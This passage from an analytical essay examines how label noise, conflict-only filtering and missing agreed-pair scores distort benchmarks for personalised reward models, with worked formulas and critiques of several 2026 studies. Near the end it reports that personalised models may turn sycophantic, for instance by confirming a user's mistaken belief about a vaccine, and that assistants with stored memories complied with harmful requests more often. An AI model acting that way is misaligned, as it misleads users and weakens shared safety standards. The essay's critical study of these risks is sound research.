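Suppose Ruth and Jonas judge 1,000 pairs, disagree about 100 of them, and each mislabel 10%. Of the 100 real conflicts, the filter keeps 82: 81 with both labels right and one with both wrong. It also keeps 162 of the 900 pairs they agree on, because one of them mislabeled the pair. Only 82 of the 244 retained pairs, or 34%, are real conflicts.

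A model that perfectly predicts both people's true preferences matches both labels on the 81 correctly labelled conflicts. On the 162 false conflicts, it correctly predicts the same choice for both people, so it matches only one of the two labels. Its score is (81 + 81)/244, or 66%, compared with 90% on the unfiltered data. Labelling errors reduce the largest possible lead over a user-blind model from 50 points to 16.

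The table repeats the calculation for other values.

| True conflict share | Error rate per label | Pairs kept | Real conflicts among them | Score of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 13% | 73% | 87% |
| 10% | 10% | 24% | 34% | 66% |
| 10% | 20% | 36% | 19% | 58% |
| 30% | 2% | 32% | 91% | 96% |
| 30% | 10% | 37% | 66% | 82% |
| 30% | 20% | 43% | 48% | 71% |

A false conflict occurs when two people agree on a pair but an error in the recorded choices makes them appear to disagree. False conflicts make up a larger share of the pairs kept when real conflicts are rare, which is another reason to use responses that divide people. Keeping many pairs doesn't show that the conflicts are real, because a higher error rate also makes the filter keep more.

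Errors that two people share do less harm than errors only one of them makes. If both overlook the same flaw in a response, they still agree, so the filter drops the pair. Errors also tend to occur when the two responses are closely matched, which is where they are most likely to make people who actually agree appear to disagree.

For the image results, Maerten and colleagues count any difference between two slider positions as a preference, so their diverging pairs probably include many near-ties. A score of 61% would be close to the best possible if the limit were 66%, but mediocre if it were 96%.

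### How often people repeat their own choices

Few preference datasets include repeat judgments by the same person. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one of the few direct measurements of whether people make the same choice again. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair was written with access to stored facts about them, and the other without. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

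If each choice has the same independent error rate *e*, a person repeats a choice with probability *s* = (1 − *e*)² + *e*². Solving for *e* gives

$$e=\frac{1-\sqrt{2s-1}}{2}$$

| Original choice | Same response preferred again | Self-agreement | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 29% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 15% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 20% |

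An error rate of 20% would make most conflict-only sets unusable, but it may be an overestimate, because a person who switched to "about the same" also counts as inconsistent. Ties made up 18% of the study's main judgements. If they were equally common among the repeats, about 14% of the repeats were outright reversals, and the error rate among firm choices would be about 9%. The sample is also small, so the overall figure has a standard error of at least 5 percentage points.

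On the other hand, for each participant the team had selected the 15 pairs with the most substantial differences out of about 100 candidates, so people may be even less consistent on ordinary pairs.

People can change their answers for reasons other than a slip. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research to separate several causes. Some people have no opinion and answer only because the task requires it. Others form a preference on the spot, based on whatever they happen to notice. Someone who picks A three times out of four has a weak preference that is still worth predicting, but a single choice isn't enough to distinguish this person from one who is guessing.

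Inconsistent annotators can strongly influence the data. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts.

Annotators may disagree because they interpret the question differently. If they have to pick the more "helpful" response, Ruth may take this to mean informative and Jonas may take it to mean emotionally supportive, even though they may agree about which response they would rather receive. Repeating the question will not expose the misunderstanding, because each will give the same answer as before. For a test of personal taste, it is safer to ask which response the person would prefer to get, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did.

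Asking people to explain their choices is not a reliable check either. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of chatbot responses and then justified their choices. On some trials, the justification page secretly showed the response they had rejected. Participants failed to notice in 91% of 200 such trials, and many praised details of the rejected response. The experiment doesn't measure how often people make wrong labels, but it means that the written explanations attached to 44% of the comparisons in Community Alignment can't confirm that the choices were stable.

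### When noise looks like taste

Without repeated choices, random variation is easy to mistake for individual taste. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked language models separately for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users and compared each user's ranking with the overall one. They used rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.04 for rankings based on the Bradley-Terry model, and they conclude that many users have fundamentally different preferences.

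These users asked 59 different questions on average. With about 20 models, each model appeared in roughly six comparisons per user, so its win rate for one user has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Even users with identical tastes would get quite different rankings. The result also depends on the rating method, as Elo ratings gave an average correlation of 0.43 on the same votes. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that the Bradley-Terry model is more sensitive to individual preferences, but it could equally be more sensitive to noise.

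Splitting each user's votes into two random halves, and deriving a ranking from each half, would help to show whether the differences between users' rankings are personal. They are personal if a user's two rankings resemble each other more than they resemble other users' rankings.

### Repeated labels and wider margins

Asking each person about every pair three times and taking the majority answer reduces a 10% error rate to 2.8%. In the example with 100 real conflicts among 1,000 pairs, the share of real conflicts in the filtered set rises from 34% to 66%, and a perfect model's score rises from 66% to 83%. But this requires 6,000 labels instead of 2,000.

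Asking Ruth and Jonas to judge again only the 244 pairs on which they disagreed takes 488 extra labels, about a quarter of the original number. The developer keeps a pair only if both repeat their choices. This loses some real conflicts, but about 66 remain, along with 15 false ones. Real conflicts now make up 82% of the set, and a perfect model scores 91%.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent across the two sessions. People who remember their first answer will tend to repeat it, including the mistakes, so the sessions should be at least a few days apart. The developer should also swap the order of the responses, as with model judges.

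Where repeated labels are impossible, requiring a margin can remove some of the weakest choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested its models on only the "much better" choices, which reduced 673 choices to 291. In the small repeat study, these choices were 15 points more consistent than the "slightly better" ones, but the standard error of that difference is about 11 points. Even if the difference is real, a margin may not be enough, because with a conflict share of 10%, using "much better" choices instead of "slightly better" ones would raise the share of real conflicts in a filtered set from 14% to only 24%.

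Maerten and colleagues tried a range of margins on their image ratings. As they widened the margin to one step on the five-step scale, excluding more near-ties, their model's accuracy rose to nearly 80%. They attribute the low initial accuracy largely to noise in near-ties. However, the best user-blind model improved almost as much, so the remaining pairs were also easier to predict from what people generally like. They report this result for all pairs, but it would be more informative for the pairs on which people disagree.

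Margins and repeated labels also matter for training. In another of Wu's experiments, 30% of a reward model's training labels were wrong. These errors changed 40% of the model's preferences when they were on the closest pairs, compared with 23% when they were on the clearest ones. A conflict-only training set with many near-ties is likely to have its errors on close pairs, where they do more harm.

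### Estimating the best possible score

A developer who cannot remove the errors can still estimate how well a perfect model would do. Its accuracy would usually be higher than the person's consistency, which Dong and colleagues treat as the upper limit. A model that always predicts a person's normal choice is wrong only when the person slips, while a repeated choice fails to match if the person slips on only one of the two occasions. Their figure of 90% self-agreement implies an error rate of about 5%, so a perfect model would score about 95%.

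This assumes that errors are spread evenly. If people are instead consistent on 80% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, self-agreement is again 90%, but no model can score above 90%. The limit on unfiltered labels therefore lies between self-agreement and 1 − *e*.

For a filtered set, the developer also needs *D*, the share of pairs on which the two users' recorded choices differ. With evenly spread errors, the true conflict share and the best possible score are

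$$c=\frac{D-(1-s)}{2s-1},\qquad \text{best score}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{c\,\sqrt{2s-1}}{2D}$$

If two people disagree on 40% of pairs (*D*) and each agrees with their own earlier choices 75% of the time (*s*), then *c* is 30% and the best possible score is about 77%. A model that scores 70% achieves about three-quarters of the possible gain over a user-blind model. If *D* is no larger than 1 − *s*, the two people disagree with each other no more than with themselves, and there is no evidence of real conflict.

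The same measurements could also arise if both people chose at random on half of the pairs and consistently on the rest. The best possible score would then be about 69%, so a model scoring 70% would have reached it. A developer should therefore report a range, or have people judge the retained pairs again to find out which ones they judge inconsistently.

The developer can also estimate a perfect model's score directly by scoring these second answers against the recorded labels as if they were a model's predictions. In the example where a perfect model scores 66%, people's second answers would score 63%, which is slightly low but still a useful benchmark.

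The performance ceiling on a conflict-only set depends on how consistently each person chooses, because the set contains individual choices. The reliability of a group's average can't replace a measure of that consistency, because individual mistakes largely cancel out in an average over many people. *LLMAdBench* (2026) measured people's preferences between chatbot responses with different advertising placements, then repeatedly split the data into random halves and compared the results. The reliability was 0.975 when the adverts were labelled and 0.966 when they were not, but the paper notes that these figures do not define a ceiling on human performance.

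## What a conflict-only score leaves out

A model can score 100% on a conflict-only set and still be wrong about every pair on which the users agree. In UF-P-2, the helpfulness and honesty users disagree on every pair, so the helpfulness user always chooses the less honest response, and the rule "pick the less honest response" predicts this user's choices perfectly. But in the earlier example about compound interest, response A was both more helpful and more honest, so both users want A, while the rule picks B.

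A real model is unlikely to learn such a crude rule. However, Poddar and colleagues filtered the UF-P-2 training data the same way as the test data, so nothing in training would correct a model that tended towards it.

The filter removes pairs on which a model should make the same choice for every user, for example because one response gets a calculation wrong or recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. A conflict-only score therefore can't show whether personalisation has made a model worse at recognising such faults.

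### How much a loss on agreed pairs can cost

Suppose 10% of the comparisons in ordinary use are conflicting (*c* = 0.1). A user-blind model is right on 90% of agreed pairs and 50% of conflicting ones. A personalised model is right on 85% and 75%. On a conflict-only set, the personalised model leads by 25 points. On the mixed set, the two models score

$$0.9\times0.90+0.1\times0.50=86\%,\qquad 0.9\times0.85+0.1\times0.75=84\%$$

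Out of 1,000 labels, the personalised model gets 25 more right on conflicting pairs and 45 fewer on agreed pairs, so it gets 20 fewer right overall.

If personalisation costs *L* points on agreed pairs and gains *G* points on conflicting ones, the two effects cancel when (1 − *c*)*L* = *cG*. The break-even conflict share is therefore

$$c^*=\frac{L}{L+G}=\frac{5}{5+25}=\frac{1}{6}$$

The personalised model is better only if the two profiles disagree on more than one comparison in six. In the unfiltered UltraFeedback pairs, where they disagree on 6%, a loss of 1.6 points on agreed pairs would cancel the 25-point gain on conflicting ones.

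This calculation weights all mistakes equally, but recommending a dangerous dose does more harm than giving Jonas a longer answer than he likes. If a mistake on an agreed pair is *k* times as harmful, *kL* replaces *L* in the formula. With *k* = 3, the break-even share in the example rises to 37.5%.

### Accuracy and safety after personalisation

Dong and colleagues measured this kind of loss with RewardBench, a general test of reward models that covers chat, reasoning and safety. Its correct answers do not depend on who is asking. The team took a reward model already trained in safety and reasoning and fine-tuned it on individual users' choices. Its safety and reasoning scores fell by as much as 20%, which they call a "personalization tax".

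The loss was greatest on the datasets where personalisation helped most. Fine-tuning on TL;DR, where people mostly agree, hardly changed the model's RewardBench scores or its accuracy in predicting preferences. Fine-tuning on Personal-LLM and P-SOUPS made it much better at predicting preferences but substantially worse at safety and reasoning.

Disagreement between users may not be the cause, though. Fine-tuning on almost any narrow dataset can make a model forget earlier training, and choices between styles contain little information about safety. Fine-tuning the same model on everyone's pooled choices would show how much of the loss comes from personalisation. The team also tested only separate models for each user. A method that freezes a shared model and fits a few weights per user may lose less.

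Information about the user can also weaken safety without any fine-tuning. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) tested assistants that store memories of their users. In most categories, they complied with harmful requests more often than the same models without memory, even though the memories were harmless. Safety dropped most in systems that retrieve detailed records of past conversations and least in one that stores more abstract memories. The study tested assistants, not reward models, but the result suggests testing each form of profile separately, since a short persona and a long list of context pairs could affect shared standards differently.

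The evidence for VPL is more reassuring but very limited. When Poddar and colleagues trained it on the honesty user's choices alone, it scored 77.16%, compared with 77.04% for the ordinary reward model. They conclude that VPL performs no worse when all users share one preference. But this VPL model was never trained on users who disagree, so the result doesn't show how learning to tell users apart affects a model's judgement on pairs where they agree. The pairs also came from UF-P-4, which leaves out every pair on which all four users agree. The check covers only one simulated user and one quality, and it doesn't test safety or reasoning.

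It may also have been too small to detect a loss that matters. If the team held out a tenth of the honesty user's 7,500 or so pairs for testing, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. That is roughly the size of the loss that would cancel VPL's 25-point gain if conflicts made up 6% of pairs. VPL's 100% on the Full version of Pets shows that it can stay accurate on agreed pairs, but those pairs only test whether it has learned that everybody likes birds and nobody likes rabbits.

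Sometimes a model should give everyone the same answer even when users disagree. Poddar and colleagues warn that a personalised model could become sycophantic or adapt to users with harmful aims, and suggest designers could list topics on which it should not personalise. Suppose Jonas prefers a response that confirms his mistaken belief about a vaccine, while Ruth prefers the accurate one. A model that favours the accurate response for both matches only one of the two labels, so a conflict-only score penalises it for doing what its designers want. Such pairs need a separate score that counts the accurate response as correct for both users.

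### Does ranking pairs predict better responses?

Developers mostly use a reward model to improve an assistant's responses, and accuracy on fixed pairs may be a poor guide to how well it does that. Ma and colleagues tested whether accuracy on Personalized RewardBench predicts this improvement in two ways. In best-of-N selection, a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, wrote 16 responses to each question and the reward model picked one. In the other test, they used a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to train the same small model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A larger model then judged how well the responses satisfied each user's rubric.

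The table shows the results for the six reward models compared, with ranks in brackets. The accuracies are simple averages over the benchmark's three domains. Without any reward model, the small language model scored 0.136.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 score | PPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% (1) | 0.226 (1) | 0.333 (1) |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% (2) | 0.187 (5) | 0.142 (4) |
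| Skywork 1B | 66.9% (3) | 0.190 (3) | 0.165 (3) |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% (4) | 0.190 (4) | 0.093 (5) |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% (5) | 0.179 (6) | 0.077 (6) |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% (6) | 0.219 (2) | 0.329 (2) |

The benchmark's Spearman's rank correlation was 0.26 with best-of-16 selection and 0.37 with PPO. PersonalRewardBench has two parts, both consisting of human choices filtered by predicted controversy. The corresponding correlations were 0.09 and 0.03 for the Chatbot Arena part, and 0.09 and 0.14 for the PRISM part.

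Six models are far too few to support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will perform in practice. With six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and about one random ordering in four would give 0.37 or more. The result also depends heavily on InternLM2 1.8B, which was last on the benchmark but second in both other tests. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90, although five models are even weaker evidence.

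The team defends the rankings by pointing out that each accuracy is measured on roughly 1,000 pairs per domain, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points. That sample size makes the individual accuracies more reliable, but it doesn't increase the number of models compared. The order of the middle four models also remains uncertain, since their averages are within 2.6 points of each other.

They also report NDCG, a measure that gives most weight to the top of the ranking. Their benchmark scores 0.92 on it for best-of-16 selection, and the other two score 0.66 and 0.70. With six models, however, a ranking gets two-thirds of the maximum score just by putting the best one first.

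The comparison also favours the team's own benchmark, because the small model answered that benchmark's questions and the judge used the rubrics from which the team had built the pairs. A fairer comparison would include responses written for PRISM's participants and judged by them. The PPO results may also reflect unstable training, because the team switched off the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. With Skywork 8B as the reward model, the score was 0.36 on lifestyle questions but only 0.02 on questions about society.

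The six are also general reward models, and the benchmark scored them without the users' profiles. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether a *personalised* reward model with a high conflict-only score would lead to better responses for each user. It may not, because 16 drafts from one model probably differ more in quality than in ways users would disagree about. Picking the best draft for Ruth would then depend largely on the judgements that a conflict-only set leaves out.

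Even for general reward models, accuracy on pairs seems to be only weakly linked to better responses. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a finding of RMB, which tests reward models in 49 real-world scenarios.

### When a profile helps and when it hurts

UXBench Pro tests whether assistants write better responses when given a profile of the user. Its 1,000 requests are based on conversations with a Chinese AI assistant, and each comes with a profile of seven coarse entries, such as the user's age group, schooling, region and how often they like or dislike responses. Seven assistants answered each request with and without the profile, and a reward model trained on users' choices compared the two answers.

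When this evaluator didn't see the profile, it preferred the answer written without the profile 62.5% of the time. When it did see the profile, that fell to 54.8%, so the profile still did slightly more harm than good on average. But the results varied widely between users. The evaluator preferred the personalised answer in 63% of comparisons involving expressive users and 61% involving critical users, but in only about 40% of those involving people who rarely or never give feedback, who make up about two-thirds of the population. Giving all five feedback groups equal weight raises the overall preference for personalised answers from 45.2% to 49.9%.

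Profiles were more useful at the start of a conversation. The personalised answer won 50.2% of comparisons without earlier dialogue but only 41.2% with it, presumably because the earlier dialogue already showed what the user wanted. Personalised answers did best on current affairs, at 51%, and worst on law and shopping, at 38%.

Hong and colleagues also tested 19 evaluators on 800 pairs of responses, each with a real user's choice between the two. They sorted the pairs into groups of 200 by what made the chosen response better, and measured how a profile changed the evaluators' accuracy.

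| What the chosen response did better | Average change in accuracy with the profile | Evaluators that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the user's preferred style | +10.7 points | 19 of 19 |
| Respected a long-term preference | +1.7 points | 10 of 19 |
| Recognised the user's current state | −0.7 points | 6 of 19 |
| Inferred what the user needed | −1.9 points | 6 of 19 |

Whether a profile improves the total score therefore depends on the mix of pairs. With a profile, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 15 points on style but lost 11.5 on inferring needs. On a test with only these two kinds of pair, the profile would raise its total score only if more than 43% of the pairs were about style. The loss is less certain than the gain because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

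These groups are not the same as agreed and conflicting pairs, since each pair has only one user's choice. The evaluator in the main test is also a model, although with profiles it predicted users' choices about as well as human annotators did (82% versus 83%). But the results suggest that a profile helps mainly where tastes differ and can mislead a model elsewhere, a pattern that a conflict-only score would miss.

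### Reporting both scores

The simplest remedy is to report accuracy on agreed and conflicting pairs separately. This takes little extra work, because the filter already uses both users' choices on every pair. Poddar and colleagues discarded about 60,000 pairs to make UF-P-2, and the discarded pairs on which both users chose the same response could serve as a second test set. Changing the profile should never change the prediction on these pairs, so developers can also count how often it does.

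The second set may have to be larger than the first, because small losses on agreed pairs matter. If two models give different answers on 10% of agreed pairs, then by the earlier formula for paired comparisons, it takes about 300 pairs to detect a loss of 5 points and about 3,100 to detect a loss of 1.6 points. Two users can agree and both be wrong, so testing accuracy and safety still requires a dataset with independently checked answers, such as RewardBench.

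Other benchmarks split their results in similar ways. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) separates general questions from questions specific to a user. A reward model that ranked first on RewardBench beat most ordinary language models on the general questions, but reward models fell behind on the user-specific ones. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) groups test comparisons by how much annotators agreed and plots how strongly reward models favour the chosen response in each group.

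A reader who has both scores can estimate a model's accuracy for any conflict share. A paper can also state the break-even share, which doesn't require an estimate of how often users disagree. Developers can then compare that break-even share with the conflict share in their own products.

That share is easy to overestimate, because people are inconsistent. Suppose two users choose differently on 36% of comparisons, far above the break-even share of 1/6 in the first example. If each of them would repeat only 68% of their own choices, as participants did in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the correction for random errors puts the true conflict share at

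$$c=\frac{0.36-0.32}{2\times0.68-1}\approx 11\%$$

With this estimate, the user-blind model is the better choice.

A conflict-only dataset can be defended as a diagnostic test, which doesn't have to represent ordinary use. An optician's chart doesn't resemble everyday reading, but it reveals poor eyesight better than a newspaper would. This is a good defence when the dataset is used to compare two ways of reading a user's profile.

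A conflict-only score is not enough to decide which model to release, because that decision depends on all the comparisons the model will face, including those on which the two profiles agree.
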